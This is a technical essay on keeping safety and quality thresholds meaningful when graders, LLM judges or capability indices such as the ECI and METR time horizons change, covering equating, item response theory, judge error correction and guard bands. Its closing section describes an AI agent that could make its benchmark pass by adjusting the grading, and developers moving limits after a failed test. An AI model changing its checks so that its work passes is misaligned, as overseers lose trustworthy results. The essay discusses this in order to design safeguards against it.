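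This was about as easy as a conversion can be, because PSA concentration has a unit, the two calibrations put patients in nearly the same order, and the manufacturer published the new cut-off. Patients could still be harmed if a doctor applied the old cut-off to a new result. *Two PSA test standards are causing problems in screening for prostate cancer*, an article on the website of the urologist William Catalona, describes a man whose PSA measures 4 on the Hybritech calibration and 3.2 on the WHO one. With a cut-off of 4, only the first result would lead to a biopsy. The article warns that this might delay the detection of some cancers by one to two years. Catalona is a consultant for Beckman Coulter, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

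Some guidelines moved the cut-off to 3.1 because of the recalibration, according to *Age-specific percentile-based prostate-specific antigen cutoff values predict the risk of prostate cancer*. In practice, however, doctors often ignore the different thresholds that manufacturers recommend. *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening* describes recent screening projects that apply a single cut-off of 3 without accounting for differences between tests, though one of them, in the Italian region of Lombardy, requires laboratories to state which test they used.

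### When no conversion works

Equating corrects for severity and the spacing of a scale, but not for the changes in order and the loss of resolution that Zhang and Yang found. Kolen similarly writes that equating tests can adjust for differences in difficulty but not for differences in content. A formula can give an algebra test and a geometry test the same average, but the scores still measure different skills. In the same way, a team can make a grader that checks facts and one that checks style pass the same share of outputs, but the two will pass different outputs.

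Moses also requires the conversion to be the same for every subgroup, which suggests another check. Suppose the new grader is 6 points stricter on average, but 2 points stricter on English texts and 10 points stricter on Hindi ones. Mean equating then converts the old cut-off of 75 to 73 for English and 65 for Hindi. If the team uses the overall cut-off of 69 for both, it accepts some English texts that would have failed before and rejects some Hindi texts that would have passed. Separate cut-offs solve the problem if the team can identify the groups and has enough anchors for each.

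A change in severity can also depend on the quality of the output, as it did with the Gemma judges. Sunkavalli found that, compared with a human rater, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay tasks, and that the pattern was reversed in another. A linear or equipercentile conversion can still work if the essays stay in roughly the same order.

Both forms also need to be highly and equally reliable. If a new grader's scores vary more at random, a team can still choose a cut-off that passes the same share of outputs. But more outputs will pass by luck, so the average quality of those that pass will be lower. The team then has to average several scores for each output or find a better grader.

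Finally, a conversion needs a link between the two scales. If the old grader is gone and nobody saved outputs with its scores or comparable human ratings, the old cut-off of 75 no longer corresponds to anything the team can measure. Kolen advises against equating when the likely error is too large. The team then has to ask people which outputs are acceptable and choose a new cut-off from their answers.

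## Thresholds on capability indices that are refitted

Scores on a capability index can change even when every grader stays the same, because the index's maintainers estimate all AI models' scores together from results on many benchmarks. When they add a benchmark or a new model's results, they refit all the scores, and older models' scores can change without those models being retested. If a developer requires extra safeguards above 150, an old model might cross that threshold only because the index was refitted.

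### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The method behind these indices, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

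The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies this to language models, with one ability for each model and one difficulty for each question.

Suppose model A gets 73% on a test whose questions all have difficulty 0, and model B gets 50% on a test whose questions all have difficulty 2. A's ability is then 1 and B's is 2, so B is more capable despite its lower percentage.

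Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat whole benchmarks as the questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes a capability increase of about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

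### Why the origin and the unit are free

Nothing in the formula fixes where the scale starts or how large its steps are. Suppose we multiply every capability and difficulty by a positive number k, add δ to all of them, and divide every slope by k:

(α / k) × [(kC + δ) − (kD + δ)] = (α / k) × k(C − D) = α(C − D)

δ and k cancel, so every predicted score stays the same. For example, a model with capability 2.5 has a predicted score of 82% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and σ(1.5) is 0.82. With k = 20 and δ = 100, the capability becomes 150, the difficulty 140 and the slope 0.15. The product is still 1.5, so the prediction is still 82%.

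Benchmark results don't determine the origin or unit of a capability scale, so someone has to choose them, as with temperature in Celsius. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting has 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets the ECI scale by fixing two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* describes absolute ECI values as "meaningless by themselves".

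Pinning two models fixes the scale only if the data connect all the other models to them. Suppose one group of models has taken only benchmarks 1 to 10 and another has taken only benchmarks 11 to 20. We could add 5 points to every capability and difficulty in the second group without changing any prediction, so we couldn't tell from the data which group is more capable. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the benchmarks would have more models in common.

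### How a refit moves old scores

Epoch AI first estimates capabilities on a provisional scale and then converts them with a straight line through the two pinned models:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Every score now depends on the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Suppose their provisional capabilities are 1.80 and 2.60, and a newer model's is 2.80. The newer model gets 155. If further benchmark results lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.55, the newer model gets 156.7, although its own data and provisional capability haven't changed. A model with a provisional capability of 3.40 moves further, from 170 to 172.7. Safety thresholds usually concern the most capable models, and because these lie beyond both pins, an error in either pin changes their scores more.

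Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed, and that it may revisit the pins. We can get a rough idea of the size of such shifts by converting the capabilities that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 to the later scale. The result depends on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet the pin refers to, because their paper lists the June 2024 version at 1.81 and the October 2024 version at 1.97. The last two columns come from a table that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

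| Model | December 2025, if the June version is 130 | December 2025, if the October version is 130 | September 2026 | 90% interval, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 135.6 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 139.1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 145.9 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

A threshold of 142 would have exempted o1 in December and covered it in September. Moving the threshold would not undo every change, because the gap between o1-mini and o1 grew while the gap between o1 and o3 shrank. A new choice of origin and unit would scale both gaps by the same factor.

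New data explain only part of the change. Epoch AI has also replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, and Aigazine reports that the index now uses each model's best result across its settings. The table therefore probably overstates the effect of a routine refit. It also shows why a pin needs to specify the exact model version, since o1's score differs by two points depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used.

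Small changes in scores matter because leading models often score close together. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. A threshold between the two would have separated models whose scores differed by less than the uncertainty in o3's score.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the order of models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore probably favour Claude models. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves changes the fit, because the halves together count about twice as much as the original.

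### Adding benchmarks without moving old scores

When adding a benchmark, a maintainer can hold old scores fixed instead of estimating them again. Suppose models with index scores of 140 and 150 get 27% and 50% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is then 150 and its slope is 0.1. A later model that gets 73% on it receives an index score of 160, and the first two models keep their scores.

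Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, apply a version of this idea, fixed-parameter calibration, to individual test questions. The technique is standard in educational and psychological testing. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit an item response model to the first dataset, using the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Group questions with similar parameters and choose one from each group as an anchor.
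3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate the parameters of its questions while those of the earlier anchors stay fixed, and choose new anchors from it.
4. Test a new model on the anchors only, estimate its ability from the answers, and predict its accuracy on the full datasets.

The researchers tested this on six datasets with 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU with 428 models. They added the datasets one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as they added more datasets.

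They compared the method with refitting everything at each step, known as concurrent calibration, and with simply averaging a model's results on randomly chosen questions. The figures below show how closely the predicted ranking on the leaderboard matched the full evaluation, where 1 means identical order:

| Method | 25 questions per dataset | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
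| Refitting everything | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Keeping the old parameters fixed reduced accuracy by almost nothing and took fewer resources, because refitting needed more with every dataset. However, with an error of 2 to 3 points, a model whose full accuracy is 81% could easily fail a threshold of 80%. Habba and colleagues also describe ability with several numbers rather than one, so a team would have to apply its threshold to the predicted accuracy.

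The method needs plenty of earlier results. On the leaderboard, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with roughly 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Choosing anchor questions that best separate strong models from weak ones led to much larger errors than choosing representative questions.

Fixed anchor questions also become less informative as models improve. Under the Rasch model, a model whose ability is 4 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 98.2% of the time, and one 5 units above does so 99.3% of the time. On 100 such questions, one unit of ability changes the expected score by only about one correct answer. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only questions that at least one reference model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, and warns that ability estimates become imprecise for models outside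 the range of the reference models. Maintainers have to add harder questions while some models still get some of the old questions wrong and some of the new ones right.

Epoch AI holds benchmark parameters fixed for a different purpose, which is to calculate separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. It then rescales each set of scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This makes all domains appear to improve at the same overall pace. If a policy compared long-term growth in two domains, the result would partly reflect this rescaling.

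### An index whose tests changed

Holding parameters fixed doesn't help if the maintainer changes what the index contains. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 61, according to a summary that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Artificial Analysis gives the same model 53 in its announcement of version 4.3, which uses a later edition of Terminal-Bench and adds AutomationBench-AA, a test of whether AI agents can automate workflows.

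| Model | At Astra's launch | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Above 61 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

No formula could convert a score of 61 to both 53 and 47. At launch, a threshold just above 61 would have covered Muse Spark but not Astra. No threshold on version 4.3 can do that, because Astra now scores higher than Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis (2026) also puts Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, though the launch summary had them level. A policy that refers to this index has to name the version, and policymakers have to decide again which models it should cover whenever the version changes.

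### A unit does not keep a measurement still

METR's time horizon has what these indices lack, a unit. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR's statistical model predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. The formula resembles an item response model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h replaces ability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. But METR bases t on measured or estimated human working times, not on the agents' results, so the scale cannot drift when METR adds new agents to the data.

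Even so, a correction in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. As METR (2026) explains, the fitting procedure had included a penalty on β that made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest agents, the suite has few tasks long enough to show where success drops below 50%, and a shallow curve puts that point too far out. Removing the penalty brought it closer. It also generally raised the 80% horizons, which depend on the slope of the same curve:

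80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a policy had required safeguards for agents with a 50% horizon of 10 hours or more. A 20% correction would have lowered an agent's measured horizon from 12 hours to 9.6 hours, and the requirement would no longer have applied. If the policy had used the 80% horizon instead, the same correction could have made a requirement apply for the first time.

Better performance can lower the measured horizon. METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow.

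METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of research tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

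A threshold of ten hours of human work sets the same standard after a correction as before, so a developer should leave it where it is and check again which models have reached it. The ECI has no such fixed unit, so choosing new pins would require moving the threshold.

Ho and colleagues also tried to interpret their capability scale in terms of an outside measure, METR's time horizons, and found a close fit (R² = 0.85). Epoch AI estimates that a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points when the index was launched. At that rate, a 20% fall in the horizon corresponds to about 1.6 points, so a threshold derived from the horizons would need revising after a correction like the one in March.

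### Indices as triggers

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page in a collection of online notes, Anthropic introduced a capability index for Claude Mythos Preview, in evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, to track how capabilities develop over time. *Epoch AI*, from the same collection, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A rule that required safeguards at "an ECI of 160" would have to state whose index applies.

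A trigger could also depend on the pace of progress instead of a score. A limit of 20 points a year would still depend on the size of a point, but a limit on the ratio between two growth rates would not, because stretching the scale multiplies both rates by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, which reports an acceleration if the growth rate of the leading models at least doubles. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. But when nothing had accelerated, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

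On real data, the detector estimated that growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024. The ratio is 1.95, just below the required 2, so it might have reached the threshold if a few benchmark results had been different. The researchers recommend using the method, together with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. With error rates like these, it would be better suited to raising an alarm than to deciding whether to release a model.

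Forecasters already set cut-offs on the public index. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides the possible scores into bands, most of them 5 points wide. Under its rules, if Epoch AI changes its method or renormalises the scores, the market uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the scores change their meaning, the person who settles the market may adjust them to make them comparable with the earlier ones. These rules could conflict. If Epoch AI moved GPT-5's score from 150 to 100, the first rule would apply the old bands to the new scores, while the second would allow the scores to be converted first. A safety policy with the same wording would leave that choice to whoever applies it, possibly the developer whose own model is close to the threshold.

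## Defining a threshold so that it outlasts its grader

A team can keep the same standard when its grader changes by defining the standard without reference to any grader's scale, then working out the matching cut-off for each new grader. The standard can be the share of outputs that people would find faulty, a comparison with a particular system, or a set of example outputs that pass and fail.

### A limit on what people would find

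Suppose a company decides that at most 5% of its support assistant's answers may contain a serious error, and that an error is serious if at least two of three trained raters call it serious under a written rubric. This limit doesn't depend on any automatic grader. But people can't read every answer, so the company has an LLM judge flag the ones with serious errors. The company then needs to know what percentage of answers the judge would flag if the true rate were 5%.

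The answer depends on two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged. The share of all answers that it flags, here called the reading, consists of real faults and false alarms:

reading = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the judge flags on average 45 of the 50 faulty answers in a batch of 1,000 and 28.5 of the 950 acceptable ones, for a reading of 7.35%. A better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, flags 47.5 faulty and 9.5 acceptable answers, for a reading of 5.7%. To keep the limit at 5% faulty answers, the company has to lower its cut-off from 7.35% to 5.7% when it switches judges.

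Solving the equation for the rate gives:

rate = (reading + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading when the true rate is 5% | 7.35% | 5.7% |
| True rate when the reading is 5% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| True rate when the reading is 7.35% | 5% | 6.8% |

If the company had written "the judge may flag at most 5% of answers", it would have allowed a true rate of only 2.3% under the old judge and 4.3% under the new one.

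### Measuring the judge's errors

The company can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Defects are usually rare, so a random sample may contain very few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 outputs have defects and 30 are borderline. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and if the judge missed one, the measured sensitivity would change by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 defective, 40 borderline and 40 routine outputs gives a steadier estimate. But borderline cases then make up half of the outputs without defects, compared with about 3% in real use, so the evaluator has to reweight them before calculating specificity.

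When faults are rare, small errors in specificity matter more than small errors in sensitivity. If the old judge's specificity is really 0.98 instead of 0.97, a reading of 7.35% means a true rate of 6.1%. Sensitivity would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.75 to have the same effect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's errors. In one example, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and accepts 30% of a very large test set. About 200 human labels are enough to make the 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, the paper's intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide for most release decisions.

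On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined was accurate enough to beat averaging the human labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. A company that has already paid for human labels should therefore check whether the judge makes its estimate more precise.

### Error rates can change with the system

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on every system. A new assistant might make fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones. Suppose 7% of its answers are faulty and the old judge catches only 60% of them, with an unchanged specificity of 0.97. The judge then flags 7.0% of all answers, which is below the 7.35% cut-off, so the assistant passes even though its true fault rate exceeds the 5% limit.

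Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. The paper summarises a judge's quality with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags faulty and acceptable answers equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a low J magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers:

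| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3's lead by the raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Lead after correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Lead by PPI++ | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models with one set of error rates made the mistake larger. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked reliable. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, the shared correction again put Qwen 2.5 ahead, by 8.9 or 5.7 points. The differences in J on these questions were small enough to be due to chance, so checking J beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

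PPI++, the method in the last row of the table, starts from human ratings of the system under test:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

The judge's verdicts adjust the human figure for any difference between the sample and the full set of outputs. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human ratings. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

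*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested corrections in simulations with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. As Fiedler reports, PPI++ was more precise than the older formula, especially with poor judges.

A company that wants its limit to last can replace the judge without any further human work, because it can run the new judge on answers that people have already labelled and calculate the new error rates. Replacing the assistant requires people to rate some of the new assistant's answers, since the old labels may no longer show how the judge errs. Once there is evidence that the error rates are stable for a particular judge and group of assistants, the company can reuse them with more confidence.

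### No worse than a reference system

A company can avoid estimating an absolute rate by requiring a new system N to produce no more faults than a reference system R under the same grader. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both systems, the equation for the reading gives:

reading of N − reading of R = J × (rate of N − rate of R)

False alarms affect both systems' readings and mostly cancel when the two are compared. As long as J is above zero, the system with more faults has the higher reading, apart from chance. A shift that affects both systems' average scores equally also cancels.

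Comparing a system with a reference model doesn't correct for a change of grader that reverses their order. Suppose the reference, R, writes short answers and averages 80, while N writes long ones and averages 78. A new judge that favours long answers might give R 76 and N 81, so N would pass without having improved. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a grader did treat two models differently, and using one of them as the reference would not have helped.

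The company also has to keep R fixed. If it compared each release with the previous one instead, small losses could add up. As long as the test questions stay the same, the company only needs R's saved outputs, because any new grader can score them. If the questions change, the company has to run R on the new ones, which is impossible if R's provider has withdrawn it.

### How AILuminate uses a reference

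AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the association MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives responses that violate a written policy. It uses a group of language models as its grader. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, most of its grades depend on a comparison:

| Grade | Share of responses that violate the policy |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
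| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times |

The reference is a composite of the two best-performing models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each type of hazard. The MLCommons benchmark page still describes grades as relative to a reference system.

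The grader's designers tried above all to avoid missing violations and accepted many false alarms in return. *AILuminate* argues that the reference's score contains the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. This is only partly true, because the grades use a ratio instead of a difference. Suppose the reference truly violates the policy in 2% of responses and a chatbot does so in 4%. The true ratio is 2, so the chatbot deserves a Fair. If the grader catches 95% of violations, the result depends on its false alarms:

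| False alarms among safe responses | Reading for the reference | Reading for the chatbot | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.84% | 6.68% | 1.38 | Good |
| 1% | 2.88% | 4.76% | 1.65 | Fair |

A more accurate grader would lower the chatbot's grade even though neither system had changed. The difference between the two readings would rise only from 1.84 to 1.88 points. A reference-based limit on the difference is therefore less likely to cause false alarms than one on the ratio.

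The top grade, Excellent, has no such protection because it uses an absolute limit. If the grader wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe chatbot would usually fail to earn it.

AILuminate's reference is also meant to change over time. A page of French results from MLCommons defines Good as a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art". If the reference's share of violations falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stays at 2.5% drops from Good to Fair. A changing reference helps a buyer compare a product with its current competitors, but a developer that wants a fixed limit would have to keep the original reference.

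MLCommons doesn't treat grades from different versions of a benchmark as interchangeable. Its rules require anyone who quotes an official grade to give the benchmark's version number and the date they retrieved the result. The integrity policy in *AILuminate* requires publishers to declare results from deprecated versions obsolete for decision-making.

### Examples on each side of the line

A written definition of a "serious error" leaves room for interpretation. The company can reduce that room by keeping a set of answers that trained raters have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, including cases close to the line. For each new judge, the company looks for the cut-off score that best separates the two groups.

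Suppose the old judge gave four unacceptable answers 58, 63, 66 and 71, and four acceptable ones 74, 77, 81 and 88. A cut-off of 73 separates them. The new judge gives the unacceptable answers 49, 57, 60 and 68, and the acceptable ones 66, 70, 75 and 83, so no cut-off separates the two groups. At 66, one unacceptable answer passes, and at 69, one acceptable answer fails. The company can look at these answers to see what each choice means in practice, and it should choose 69 if letting a bad answer through is the more serious mistake.

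Clear cases help less with this decision. When Shahidi and colleagues tested their grader for coding agents on 142 tasks, it always accepted the code change that developers had adopted. It never accepted a change that only added a comment, a change written for another task, or meaningless padding of the right length. These results show that the grader works at a basic level, but many cut-offs would produce them. Changes that covered only half of the necessary files passed between 8% and 28% of the time. Such cases test the grader closer to the cut-off, but people first have to decide whether half a change is ever acceptable.

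A small set of examples can't establish how often a grader makes mistakes. If a new judge places all 30 representative examples correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. As with anchors, the company should keep some examples private so that developers can't train a system or grader on them.

Examples work well with a limit on the fault rate. The examples show what counts as a fault, and the limit sets how often the system may produce one.

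### How large a guard band should be

Even a well-defined limit needs a guard band, because a system slightly above the limit can score below it by chance. For a limit of 0.50 on a test with 1,000 independent items, the calculation is:

1. The standard error at the limit is √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158.
2. For 95% one-sided confidence, multiply it by 1.645, which gives 0.026.
3. Subtract this from the limit: 0.50 − 0.026 = 0.474.

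A system must therefore score about 0.474 or lower. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 0.49 against xAI's limit of 0.5, would have failed this stricter rule.

The calculation is valid only if the items are independent. If the 1,000 items are really 200 situations with five nearly identical versions each, the test provides little more information than 200 independent items would. The guard band then grows to about 0.058, and the system's measured score must be 0.442 or lower.

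So far, this covers only the choice of test items. The company in the earlier example also has to allow for uncertainty about its judge. Suppose it estimated the old judge's specificity of 0.97 from 400 acceptable answers and its sensitivity of 0.90 from 100 faulty ones. The formula from Lee and colleagues, without their adjustments for small samples, gives this standard error for a reading at the limit:

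√(0.0735 × 0.9265 / 1,000 + 0.95² × 0.97 × 0.03 / 400 + 0.05² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.0117

The terms under the root represent uncertainty from the test items, the specificity and the sensitivity, in that order. The judge may flag at most 6.0% of answers if we count only the test items, and at most 5.4% if we count all three. Almost all of the extra margin comes from the specificity, so the company would gain more from labelling additional acceptable answers than additional faulty ones.

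A guard band also makes some good systems fail. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.474 has only about an even chance of passing the first test. A larger test helps, since with 4,000 independent items the measured rate only has to be 0.487 or lower. But reducing the uncertainty about the judge requires more human labels, not more test items.

Official guidance does not specify the size of the margin. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to report uncertainty, for instance as confidence intervals. The document does not cover how to interpret results. The US standards agency NIST has published a separate report on statistical models for AI evaluations, which NIST's *New Report* presents as a way to improve the evaluations' statistical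 validity.

### Freeze, re-score or convert

When a better grader becomes available, a team can keep the old one, score past systems again with the new one, or convert the cut-off:

| Option | What the team must have kept | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old grader | The model, prompt and settings | Running an outdated model and living with its flaws | The provider withdraws the model |
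| Re-score past systems | All outputs and everything else the grader needs to read | A new grading run for each system | Nobody saved the outputs |
| Convert the cut-off | Anchors with their old scores | New scores for the anchors, and some conversion error | The new grader changes the order too much |

Freezing the grader gives the most direct comparison with earlier results, but a team can rely on this only if it runs its own copy of the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through his audit of essay judges, and users of Perspective API will lose that grader altogether. A frozen grader also keeps its known errors, and developers have more time to tune their systems to those errors.

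Re-scoring past systems lets the team compare all systems under the better grader. The International Network's guidance requires the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system, so a team that follows it can't compare a new system's score with an old score from a different grader. Re-scoring 20 past systems with 1,000 outputs each takes 20,000 gradings, while converting the threshold might take only 100.

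Shahidi and colleagues wanted to test several deliberately faulty graders on coding agents' work, but they had not saved the agents' code changes. They had to run four models again, on 56 new tasks. One of the models and the software that ran them were newer than before. In this rerun, even the normal grader showed a large enough gap between models in only three of the five comparisons that mattered. Saved outputs would have avoided the extra runs and kept the tasks and models the same.

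The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, to record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to number each version of the evaluation. Its guidance reserves new major version numbers for significant changes in design, and a change of grader that requires a new cut-off seems to qualify.

Re-scoring is usually the best choice if the outputs still exist, because it doesn't require a formula that relates the two scales. The team still has to set the new cut-off from human labels, examples or a reference system. Conversion is useful when re-scoring would cost too much or when only the anchors remain. Keeping the old grader running during the changeover makes sense in either case.

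### When the old and new graders disagree

During a changeover, one grader may pass a system that the other fails. If the team hasn't decided beforehand what to do, it can choose the grader that gives the result it wants. A workable rule could look like this:

1. Before scoring any new system, the team sets the new grader's cut-off using labelled outputs from earlier systems. It also fixes the date on which the new grader takes over.
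2. Until that date, both graders score every new system. If they agree, their result stands.
3. If they disagree, the team doesn't release the system yet. People rate all outputs on which the graders gave different verdicts, and a random sample of the others.
4. The human-judged rate, with its guard band, decides whether the system passes.
5. If the ratings show that the new grader misses more serious faults than the old one, the team postpones the switch.

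Suppose the old judge flags 73 of 1,000 answers and the new one flags 57. Both flag 45 of the same answers, so they disagree on 40: 28 that only the old judge flagged and 12 that only the new one did. People rate these 40 and find 4 faulty. If all 45 answers that both judges flagged are faulty too, there are 49 known faults, just below the limit of 50. But both judges may have missed faults among the other 915 answers, and two such faults would put the system over the limit, so people also have to check some of the answers on which the judges agree. Even without such faults, the system would fail a rule with a guard band on these figures.

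Permanently requiring a pass from both graders would be simpler, but it would reject more good systems. If each grader passes a good system 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the system passes both only about 90% of the time. Accepting a pass from either grader would let more bad systems through. If each grader wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time, again independently, the system has almost a 10% chance of being accepted.

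MLCommons (2026) also describes a dual-path review for boundary cases, because an LLM judge has limits when a prompt is ambiguous or depends on cultural context. A team making a release decision can likewise reserve expensive human review for the outputs that are hardest to grade.

### Who may change a limit

There is a good argument that developers should not recalibrate their own limits. A company that wants to release a finished model has a strong reason to find fault with a test the model has just failed. Even an honest team will probably look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one. If the company can change the grader, the cut-off or the test after seeing the score, the limit may not constrain it at all.

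Shahidi and colleagues faced a similar problem with an AI agent that builds benchmarks. The agent had to produce a benchmark on which stronger models scored higher than weaker ones, and it could have done this by adjusting the grading. They therefore allowed changes to the grader only on evidence from outside the benchmark it was building. The agent could change the pass threshold only after trying other repairs, and it needed human approval to lower the threshold twice in a row.

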